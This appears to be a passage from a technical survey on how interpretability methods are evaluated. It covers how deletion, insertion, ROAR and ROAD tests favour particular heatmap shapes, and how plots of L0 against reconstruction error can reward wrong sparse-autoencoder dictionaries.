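With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than a random ranking, and the confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM, a variant meant to be more faithful, scored 0.358, slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the gap between Grad-CAM and the random ranking grew to 0.176. Almost all of the change came from the random ranking, since Grad-CAM's score stayed between 0.323 and 0.347. Black patches had made removing arbitrary tissue nearly as damaging as removing the right tissue. The "black" value was far below any in the test scans, and using the darkest value in each scan instead restored most of the gap.

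Poolpol and colleagues varied what replaced the deleted patches but not the patch size, so their results don't show what removing larger or smaller patches would have done. The results also don't isolate the effect of shape, because Grad-CAM uses information about the network and also arranges its patches differently from a random ranking.

*endoExplain* (2026), by Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, also used random deletion as a check, in this case on classifiers that detect polyps in colonoscopy images. Replacing the 20% of pixels ranked highest in the heatmap with an average colour lowered the network's score, but so did replacing a random 20%. A fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that the heatmap identified pixels that were especially important to the network.

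Some of the disagreement between replacements would remain even if the altered images were familiar to the model. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 heatmap methods and found that the ranking changed with the replacement. They then proved that the same happens with a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, while adding random noise to it changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight. So a pixel with a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1 matters less than one with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9 if the test uses zeros, but more if it uses noise. Integrated Gradients and other methods that take the pixel's value into account are the best possible with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best possible with noise. Both results are correct, because the first test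 measures how much a pixel contributes to the output and the second measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that pixel.

Picard and colleagues wanted to replace deleted parts of a deep network's input with something that removes the information but still leaves the input looking normal. None of the existing replacements they tried did both. They propose generating an image for each network that produces no activity in its second-to-last layer, and report that this is a better compromise.

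The reliability of a replacement also depends on the size of the deleted patches. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how well a network still recognises an image after random superpixels are replaced, and treated good recognition as a sign of a reliable replacement. Simple fills, such as an average colour, were more reliable with large superpixels, while inpainting, including with a diffusion model that generates realistic content for the gap, was more reliable with small ones.

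But neighbouring pixels reveal what was in a small gap, so the network may remain confident because it has lost little information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found this when it filled each segment with its average colour. Smaller segments lost less information, and a segment of one pixel would not change at all. With this fill, a scattered map would look unfaithful however accurate it was, whereas filling the pixels with black exaggerates their importance. Whether the test favours or penalises scattered maps can therefore depend on how the researcher fills the deleted pixels.

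This makes it hard to interpret the alternative test that Cohen and colleagues propose. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the top-ranked areas as the network's second choice of class, and check whether the prediction switches to that class. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM or another method, FullGrad, ranks above SmoothGrad on this test. But the generator works badly on isolated pixels, so the test first pools each map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The new ranking may be due to the realistic replacement, the coarser grain or the stricter criterion. When the researchers repainted single pixels, the test worked much less well. They also asked 22 people to compare maps on which the tests disagreed, and most preferred the maps that ranked higher on the new test. That measures plausibility, and people might prefer a compact map whether or not it is faithful.

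### Sharp maps for deletion, blurred maps for insertion

Deletion and insertion tests favour maps of different shapes, even though a faithful map that ranks pixels in the right order should do well on both. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) presents a method that divides the image into a grid and estimates how strongly the output depends on each cell. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with grids of 5 to 10 cells a side, finer grids improved the deletion score but worsened the insertion score. The paper argues that this trend explains why its method leads on deletion while RISE, which builds smooth maps by averaging many random masks, does well on insertion.

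A map from a finer grid may also contain more information about the network, so this experiment mixes detail with shape. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, come closer to separating them. They took gradient maps for 200 ImageNet photographs and averaged each map within groups of pixels. The groups were superpixels, square patches or random sets of pixels, and their number was the same in each case. These are the scores for the plain gradient, in percent:

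| Groups | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (single pixels) | 14.0 | 54.2 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 |
| Squares | 21.4 | 58.0 |
| Random sets | 23.0 | 42.9 |

The squares are the most revealing case. Averaging over squares consults neither the network nor the content of the photograph. It only discards detail, so the result cannot contain more information about the network than the original map did. Yet the insertion score rose by 3.8 points. (Superpixels do follow the content of the photograph, which may account for their larger gain.)

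If averaging noisy gradients had uncovered a better order, deletion should have improved as well. It became much worse, so at least one of the two tests must be affected by something other than the accuracy of the order. The insertion gain was smaller for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, at 1.3 and 0.6 points, and a sparse version of SmoothGrad lost 1.2 points. Squares worsened the deletion score for all four methods. Gong and colleagues used averaging to make maps from separately trained networks agree more, which it did. They weren't trying to make the maps more faithful.

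The insertion test probably favours blobs because of the image it starts from. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image lay from the network's usual inputs. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from those inputs, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. They conclude that insertion rewards whichever map gets back to an image like the usual inputs in the fewest steps. A classifier can recognise a connected piece of a gazelle on a black background, but the same number of isolated pixels looks like static.

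### Settings that pick the winner

The way a deletion benchmark is set up can change how it ranks explanation methods. Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of the test by combining four numbers of superpixels, from 25 to 5,000, with five ways of filling in the deleted areas and two networks. They used each version to rank a handful of standard methods and a random baseline. Deleting the most important superpixels first gave 17 different rankings, and deleting the least important first gave 23.

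They then looked for the setting that best predicted how closely a ranking matched the most common one. When they removed the most important superpixels first, the number of superpixels and the type of replacement were equally predictive, each with a correlation of 0.57. When they removed the least important first, the number of superpixels was more predictive, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.41 for the type of replacement. The choice of network mattered less in both cases. With the replacements that disrupted the networks most, the random baseline consistently beat established methods.

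An author who wants a particular method to win can exploit this. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed how in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, using only settings common in the literature. They varied the number of pixels deleted per step, the replacement (two kinds of noise, or blur) and whether to normalise the scores, giving 18 combinations. They compared the plain gradient, LRP and Kernel SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution from the effect of removing many subsets of pixels.

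On a set of small chest X-rays, any of the three methods could come first, depending on the settings. The margins were sometimes tiny, as when Kernel SHAP beat the gradient by 19.55 to 19.95. On handwritten digits, changing the replacement from noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. On ImageNet, the plain gradient came first whichever of the three methods the settings were chosen to favour, although it had the worst average rank across all the settings. A researcher who develops a method with one replacement and then evaluates it with the same one has chosen a favourable setting, even without meaning to.

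Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a convenient setting but cannot remove a bias that all the settings share. All 18 combinations deleted individual pixels in order of score, so if single-pixel deletion favours speckled explanations, the averaged ranks will too.

Blücher and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to run the test in both directions and subtract:

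$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most important first}}.$$

They call this the symmetric relevance gain. A replacement that disrupts the network lowers both curves, and much of the damage cancels out. Across the same 40 versions, the number of different rankings fell to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) also compares against a reversed ranking. But when Picard and colleagues tried the symmetric score on more methods and more replacements, some of the instability remained.

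The subtraction also corrects for shape only in special cases. Reversing a random ranking of pixels gives another random ranking, so random speckle scores zero on average. A randomly placed disc may not, because the test cuts out the disc in one direction and deletes everything around it in the other, which leaves two very different pictures. The two areas being subtracted may then differ even though the disc contains no information about the network.

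These choices matter more when a method trains on the test itself. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to draw the heatmaps that get the best deletion and insertion scores. They warn that training on single pixels would risk exploiting high-frequency artefacts, which are weaknesses of the particular classifier. To avoid this, they average the scores within the cells of a grid, with 7 to 28 cells a side, and penalise isolated peaks. The resulting maps are compact and follow the outlines of objects. On one of their two classifiers, the method's deletion score was 0.138, against 0.142 for the best competitor. They say the coarse grid and the penalty helped make the maps compact, so the compactness isn't independent evidence that the classifier relies on compact regions.

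## Removing regions and retraining the model

A deletion test shows a network pictures unlike any it was trained on, so its score may fall only because the holes confuse it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new network on pictures that already have the holes. If the new network still does badly, the likely reason is that the missing pixels held information it needed. They called the test RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It has five steps:

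1. Train a classifier, and make a heatmap for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better score for the heatmaps.
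5. Repeat with other shares and other explanation methods.

This is expensive. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

One of their experiments shows why they thought the extra computation for retraining was necessary. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. So about five sixths of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs and one sixth from the loss of information.

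They also tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the class. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

On real photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Like SmoothGrad, both compute heatmaps for many noisy copies of an image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the values and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the picture. They left the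 reason to future work.

They also conceded two limitations. The test measures the accuracy of the retrained network, which is not the network that the heatmap explains. And if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. This second limitation turned out to matter a great deal, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information.

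### Class information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also creates a new problem, because a network trained on pictures with blanked-out regions can learn from the blanks themselves. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the test blanks out that side. The retrained network never sees the object, but it can still answer correctly by checking which side is blank. Its accuracy therefore stays high, so the test gives the good heatmap a bad score.

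Rong and colleagues describe the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when we learn another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

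The left side is the class information in the altered image, which largely determines how accurate the new network can be. The feature information is how much can be learned about the class from the remaining pixels when the mask is already known, and this is what the test is supposed to measure. The mask information is how much can be learned about the class from the shape of the holes alone. The mitigator is how much more the mask would add once the altered image has been seen, and it is large when the mask is hard to infer from that image.

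In the left-or-right example, suppose that both sides are equally common and that the background contains no information about the class. The feature information is then 0 bits and the mask information is 1 bit. If the test paints the removed pixels black, the mask is visible in the picture, so the mitigator is 0. The total is then 1 bit, and the new network can be right every time. If the test could fill the gap so well that nobody could find it, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the total 0, and the new network would have to guess.

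Real heatmaps leak a lot of information in this way. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without the pixels of the photographs, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 84.5% for a network trained on the full photographs. When they ran ROAR on the same heatmaps, the new network's accuracy was about 75% whether they removed 10% or 50% of the pixels.

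Leakage can also help a bad heatmap. In the version of the test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels, higher accuracy gives the heatmap a better score. A heatmap that made the test blank pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other would get a perfect score, although it gives no information about which pixels matter.

### Hiding the mask

To stop the leak, Rong and colleagues fill the removed pixels with values that are hard to tell from the real ones. They assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of the eight around it:

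$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

If the direct neighbours of a missing pixel have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the filled value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When some of the neighbours are missing too, the equations for the missing pixels are linked, and a computer solves them together. The method then adds a little random noise, since a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages. Rong and colleagues call this noisy linear imputation. They trained a small network to find the filled pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the filling was a fixed colour, and many more with noisy linear imputation.

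Hiding the mask made the rankings of eight explanation methods more consistent. Rong and colleagues compared the ranking they got by removing the most important pixels first with the one they got by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01 (1 would mean identical rankings). With the new filling, which hides the mask, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it. Their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), uses the original network and takes about 1% of ROAR's computing time.

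The evidence for ROAD is weaker on larger pictures. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the agreement between the two removal orders was −0.03 with ROAD and 0.32 with a fixed colour and no retraining. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were close together there, so small differences could change the methods' ranking. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ran ROAD in both removal orders on one network for satellite images and one for food. No two of the four rankings had a correlation above 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. They also object that ROAD replaces a pixel with another substantial value rather than removing it.

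ROAD can undo much of the removal when the missing pixels are scattered, but not when they form a block. An isolated missing pixel has eight intact neighbours, so ROAD's filling comes close to restoring it. Inside a large hole, the filling can only blend the colours around the edge, and the original detail is lost.

### Blurring a map cannot add information

An early hint that ROAR favours smooth heatmaps came from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which presents the InputIBA method. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps scored slightly better than InputIBA. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed InputIBA's maps and ran the test again. The score rose to about the level of the other two.

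Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised in June 2026, show why such an improvement is suspicious. Blurring replaces each value in a heatmap with a weighted average of the values around it. Like the averaging over squares by Gong and colleagues, this needs no access to the network. Write $F$ for the network together with the explanation method, $X$ for the image, $A$ for the heatmap and $\tilde{A}$ for its blurred version. Since $\tilde{A}$ depends on $F$ only through $A$, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

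$$I(F;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(F;A\mid X).$$

Blurring the heatmap for a given image can't add information about the network, and neither can max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby. If ROAR measured how much a heatmap reveals about the network, neither operation could improve its score.

But ROAR measures how much the altered images reveal about the class, as a two-pixel counterexample shows. Suppose every image has a left and a right pixel, each black or white, and two classes are equally common. The right pixel always matches the class, and the left one matches it 70% of the time. One network uses only the left pixel and another uses only the right. The test removes one pixel from each image and trains a new network on the remaining pixel.

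An accurate heatmap marks the pixel that the network uses. Now process that heatmap by discarding its values and marking the right pixel every time. The new network's accuracy is then as follows, where lower is better for the heatmap:

| Network being explained | Accurate map | Map that always marks the right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the left pixel | 100% | 70% |
| Uses the right pixel | 70% | 70% |
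| Average | 85% | 70% |

The processed map scores better on average, even though it is the same for both networks and so contains no information about either. It scores better because it removes the pixel that is more useful for predicting the class, and the test doesn't measure whether the network used that pixel.

However, the inequality concerns the total information in a heatmap, while ROAR uses only the ranking of the pixels. Averaging neighbouring values in a noisy heatmap could move some of the truly important pixels up the ranking, even though the blurred map contains less information overall. So when a blurred map beats the original, a defender of ROAR can say that the blur removed noise. Ruling this out requires heatmaps that contain no information about the network.

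### One rectangle against scattered pixels

Song and colleagues ran that experiment on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 species of birds. In one version they removed pixels at random positions. In the other they removed a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice depends on a network or on what the photograph shows. These are the accuracies after retraining:

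| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

At 50% removal, the gap is 43 percentage points in favour of the rectangle, and only the shape can explain it. Removing a rectangle covering a tenth of the picture lowered accuracy more than removing 70% of the pixels at random. This is almost the check proposed earlier for the gazelle photograph, with a rectangle instead of a disc, and ROAR fails it by a wide margin.

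The gap is so large because a new network can learn to work around scattered holes. When half of the pixels are missing at random, the chance that a missing pixel has lost all eight of its neighbours is 1 in 256. Nearly every missing pixel has an intact one next to it, usually of a similar colour. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a square hole of the same total area is about 158 pixels across, so its centre is about 79 pixels from the nearest intact one. If the hole covers the bird's head, nothing outside it shows what the head looked like. Hooker and colleagues had warned about this redundancy among pixels. Accuracy holds up until all the pixels that carry the same information are gone, and a block removes them together.

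Deletion without retraining can favour the opposite shape, as in Wang and Wang's experiment with random speckle. Retraining exposes the network to isolated holes, so speckle loses that advantage, but neighbouring pixels are still redundant, which favours blocks. A researcher who switches from deletion to ROAR to avoid one shape preference may therefore get the other.

The result also changes how we should read the original ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking of single pixels as their baseline. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat it easily, but they removed whole objects, and on CUB-200 removing a meaningless rectangle also beats it easily. The two methods may well have found what their networks relied on, but beating random pixels doesn't establish that.

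### Blurred maps under ROAR and ROAD

Song and colleagues then blurred or max-pooled the output of real explanation methods before the test ranked the pixels. They did this on CUB-200, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The table shows how many of the 81 comparisons with the unprocessed map came out in favour of the processed one:

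| Test | Max-pooling | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 | 76 |
| ROAD | 76 | 78 |

The gains were largest on CUB-200. Noise reduction may account for some of them, but the random rectangle also had a large advantage, even though it had no signal to denoise.

Grad-CAM was an exception, with inconclusive results on all three datasets. Song and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of its maps, which leaves little fine detail for a blur to remove.

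To measure how blurry a map is, they use total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. For a mask $m$, in which removed pixels are 1 and the others are 0, a simple version is

$$\text{TV}(m) = \sum_{i,j} |m_{i+1,j} - m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1} - m_{i,j}|.$$

This is the number of places where a removed pixel borders an intact one, which was about 18,000 for the scattered gazelle map and 320 for the disc. It depends only on the shape of the mask.

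Song and colleagues plotted the unprocessed explanation methods by total variation and accuracy after retraining, and the points lay close to a straight line. The line explained more than 80% of the variation in accuracy for every dataset and every share removed, so one could have predicted most of the ROAR ranking from how speckled the masks were.

This fit alone doesn't show that ROAR is biased. A method that correctly finds the bird will also tend to draw compact maps, so faithfulness and low total variation could go together. The evidence for a shape preference comes from the experiments that deliberately changed the shape, especially the random masks. The fit gives an idea of how much of a typical ranking could be due to shape.

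### Two separate faults

The preference for blurry maps is separate from mask leakage, though both concern the shape of the mask. Song and colleagues drew their random masks without looking at the class, so the mask information $I(C;M)$ is zero and nothing can leak. The rectangle scores better because it reduces the feature information, which is the term Rong and colleagues wanted the test to measure. ROAD doesn't solve this problem because hiding the mask stops a network from inferring the class from the holes but doesn't restore what was inside a large hole.

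The two faults can also shift a heatmap's score in opposite directions. Leakage raises the new network's accuracy, which counts against the heatmap, while removing a connected region lowers the accuracy, which counts in the heatmap's favour. Both may affect a compact map that follows the outline of an object.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in *F-Fidelity* in which leakage may have outweighed any preference for blurry maps. They took Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. More noise makes a map worse, but ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. A preference for blurry maps would have favoured the cleaner ones, because noise breaks up Grad-CAM's smooth blobs. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to leakage and perhaps to the retrained networks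 failing to converge. This is plausible, because random noise also dilutes whatever the mask reveals about the class. ROAR ranked SmoothGrad-Squared maps mostly correctly.

Their own test, F-Fidelity, trains a copy of the network a little further on images with random parts removed. It uses the same copy for every explanation method, so the copy can't learn a connection between one method's masks and the classes. The test then removes a random portion of the highest-ranked pixels, never more than was removed from the training images. It ranked the noisy Grad-CAM maps in roughly the right order for CIFAR-100 and exactly the right order for the Tiny ImageNet dataset. But these experiments varied only the noise, so they don't show whether F-Fidelity would score a blurred map above its sharper original.

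### A fact about photographs

Defenders of ROAR could reply that the test scores the rectangle correctly, because a connected region holds more information about the class than the same number of scattered pixels.

That is a fact about photographs of birds, and it would hold even if nobody had ever trained a network that needed explaining. Song and colleagues' random masks didn't involve such a network, so the accuracies of 0.71 and 0.28 would be the same whichever network was being explained. An attribution map, however, is supposed to show which pixels a particular network used.

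Suppose a bird classifier relies on the fine texture of feathers and takes a little evidence from pixels all over the body, so its correct heatmap is scattered. ROAR removes those pixels and trains a new network, which may learn to recognise the species by the outline of the bill instead. Accuracy would then stay high, so the correct heatmap would score badly. A rectangle over the bird's head would score well, although the original classifier did not rely on the head more than on other parts of the body.

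Hooker and colleagues argued that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This inference is reasonable when two explanations remove regions of similar shape, because the remaining pixels then make up for the loss about equally well. It fails when one explanation removes scattered pixels and the other removes a solid block. ROAR is better suited to a question about the data, namely which pixels carry class information that a new network couldn't find elsewhere in the image.

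Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD, but they recommend reporting total variation alongside the scores and not declaring one method superior based on ROAR alone. They also limit their findings to images, because redundancy takes other forms in other data. In a table of unrelated measurements, for instance, neighbouring columns don't help to fill in a missing one, so removing a block of columns is no different from removing scattered ones. Other researchers have proposed retraining tests whose results don't depend on the coordinates used to represent the input.

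ROAR and ROAD both remain in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) modifies Integrated Gradients so that the path from the black image to the photograph adds large structures first and fine detail last. The resulting maps have less speckle. Under ROAR on CIFAR-10, the retrained network's accuracy fell to about 30% when half of the pixels were removed, lower than for any competing method. The method also had the best ROAD score on all three networks tested with ImageNet.

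Kim and colleagues say that the way they construct the path doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and they offer the test results as evidence for it. But smoother maps score better on these tests. On insertion, which also tends to favour smooth maps, their method beat its closest rival on ImageNet by 0.03 to 0.05 on each network. On deletion, which tends to favour speckle, it led by less than 0.001 on two of the networks and lost on the third. Either greater faithfulness or greater smoothness could produce these results. Blurring the older methods' maps until they had the same total variation as the new ones, and then comparing the scores, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

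## Sparsity in the scoring of feature dictionaries

Deletion and retraining tests favour some shapes of heatmap as a side effect, whereas sparsity is a stated goal for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers train an SAE to use few latents at a time, then count the active latents again when they compare it with other SAEs.

As before, $x$ stands for the model's activations, $z$ for the latents and $\hat{x}$ for the SAE's approximation of $x$. The original training method minimises this loss:

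$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \lambda \underbrace{\sum_i |z_i|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller penalty. The penalty adds up the sizes of the activations because a count of active latents changes in whole steps, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it directly. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that this penalty also makes the activations too small. If a latent's correct activation is 1 and its actual activation is $z$, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent reaches only 0.9.

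Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input, BatchTopK keeps $k$ per input on average, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

### The plot of L0 against error

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by training each one at several levels of sparsity and plotting each dictionary's reconstruction error against its L0. The error falls as L0 rises, because more active latents allow a closer approximation. Researchers judge the design with the lowest curve to be the best.

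Researchers who use this plot to rank dictionaries assume that a dictionary with a smaller error, shown on the vertical axis, has directions closer to the ones the model uses. They treat L0, on the horizontal axis, as a free choice with no correct value. Chaudhry and colleagues contrast this with compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing in which the sparsity level is an unknown property of the data. Comparing two curves at the same L0 also assumes that the true dictionary would have the lowest error there.

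*SAEBench* describes an extreme case in which the plot fails. An SAE with unlimited latents could have a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, with only one active at a time. Its error would be zero and its L0 would be 1, the best position on the plot, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing. *SAEBench* therefore treats a good curve as necessary but not sufficient.

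### Why researchers ask for sparsity

Reconstruction alone can't identify the right dictionary. An SAE with two latents for each dimension of the activations, one for positive values and one for negative, reproduces every activation exactly, and so does any rotated version of it. Requiring that only a few latents be active at once rules out nearly all of these dictionaries.

Sparsity is also a plausible requirement, because a model may represent many thousands of concepts, but few of them apply to any one word. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of "Canada", which a model might represent by combining directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

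When features are sparse, an SAE can find them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated artificial activations from four features that fired rarely and independently, and their SAE recovered all four perfectly. *SAEBench* found that classifiers on the language model Gemma-2-2b recognised concepts better with a few SAE latents than with the same number of raw activation values.

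So sparsity is a reasonable working hypothesis, but it doesn't follow that a dictionary with less error at a given L0 is more accurate.

### A correct dictionary with a larger error

A model has two features, represented by perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1. On half of the inputs, both features are present, so the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. On a quarter, only $f_1$ is present, and on the other quarter, only $f_2$. An input has 1.5 features on average. An SAE has two latents and no biases, and only one latent may fire per input.

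The true dictionary has one latent pointing along $f_1$ and the other along $f_2$. It reconstructs a lone feature perfectly, but when both features are present it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. Its expected error is therefore 0.5.

Now tilt each latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the other feature. A lone feature no longer lines up with its latent, and the error is $\sin^2\theta$. But either latent now captures part of both features when they occur together, and the error there falls to $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The expected error is

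$$E(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The average error is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2$, which puts $\theta$ at about 32 degrees. The wrong dictionary then has an error of 0.28 for a lone feature and 0.11 for the pair. Its average error is 0.19, less than half that of the right dictionary.

The ranking reverses if both latents may fire on the same input:

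| Latents allowed per input | True dictionary | Tilted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The true dictionary now reconstructs everything, but the tilted one still can't reconstruct a feature that appears alone. Activations can't be negative, so one latent can't cancel the unwanted part of the other.

Each tilted latent contains 0.85 of one feature and 0.53 of the other. A researcher who turned up the first latent to strengthen $f_1$ would also strengthen $f_2$, and the plot would not show this.

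### From two features to fifty

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that ordinary training leads to the same mistake. They used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, slightly too low. It moved away from the correct dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative. They suggest that in a language model this could give a latent for French poetry a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

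They then built a larger model with 50 features in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common feature was present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%. The features were randomly correlated, and the true L0 was 11. They trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned every feature correctly. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were still correct.

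At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE, whose latents were all wrong, had an error of 2.73 on 100,000 new samples, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary also had the larger error at the other values of L0 tested below 11. A researcher who invented a training method that found the true features could therefore reject it because of a plot of error against L0.

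Better training would not solve this, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is also present, but the limit on active latents excludes latent $j$. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If latent $i$ tilts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$, the expected error changes at the rate

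$$\left.\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0.$$

The error on pairs starts to fall immediately, while the error on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. In the two-feature example, a tilt of one degree raises the expected error from lone features by about 0.0002 and lowers the expected error from pairs by about 0.017. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

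The proof assumes perpendicular features, an encoder that mirrors the decoder, and no biases. Under these assumptions, features only need to occur together for mixing to arise, even if they are uncorrelated. But in the five-feature experiments, the mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero. This may be because a trained SAE has a bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature, leaving only the correlated part for other latents to absorb.

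Training with too low an L0 can also cause errors that persist after the L0 is corrected. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, many latents remained wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 produced the correct features.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that they could measure without them. If many latents have absorbed a share of the same feature, their directions will be more alike. The proposed measure is the average similarity between all pairs of the $h$ latents' directions $w_i$, ignoring the sign:

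$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|.$$

In the two-feature example, this measure is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.89 for the tilted one. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the similarity rose sharply as L0 dropped below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which trains classifiers to recognise labelled concepts from a few latents, peaked at around the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimated the correct L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed, including ones trained on large models, had an L0 below 100.

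The results count against assuming that any L0 is acceptable if it is low enough. They don't count against sparsity itself, since 200 active latents out of 32,768 is only 0.6%.

The similarity measure can't identify the correct L0 exactly. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, its curve was nearly flat over a wide range above an L0 of 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may be no single correct value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too rarely and others too often. The correct value also depends on the size of the dictionary. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the 50-feature model had an effective true L0 of 7.6.

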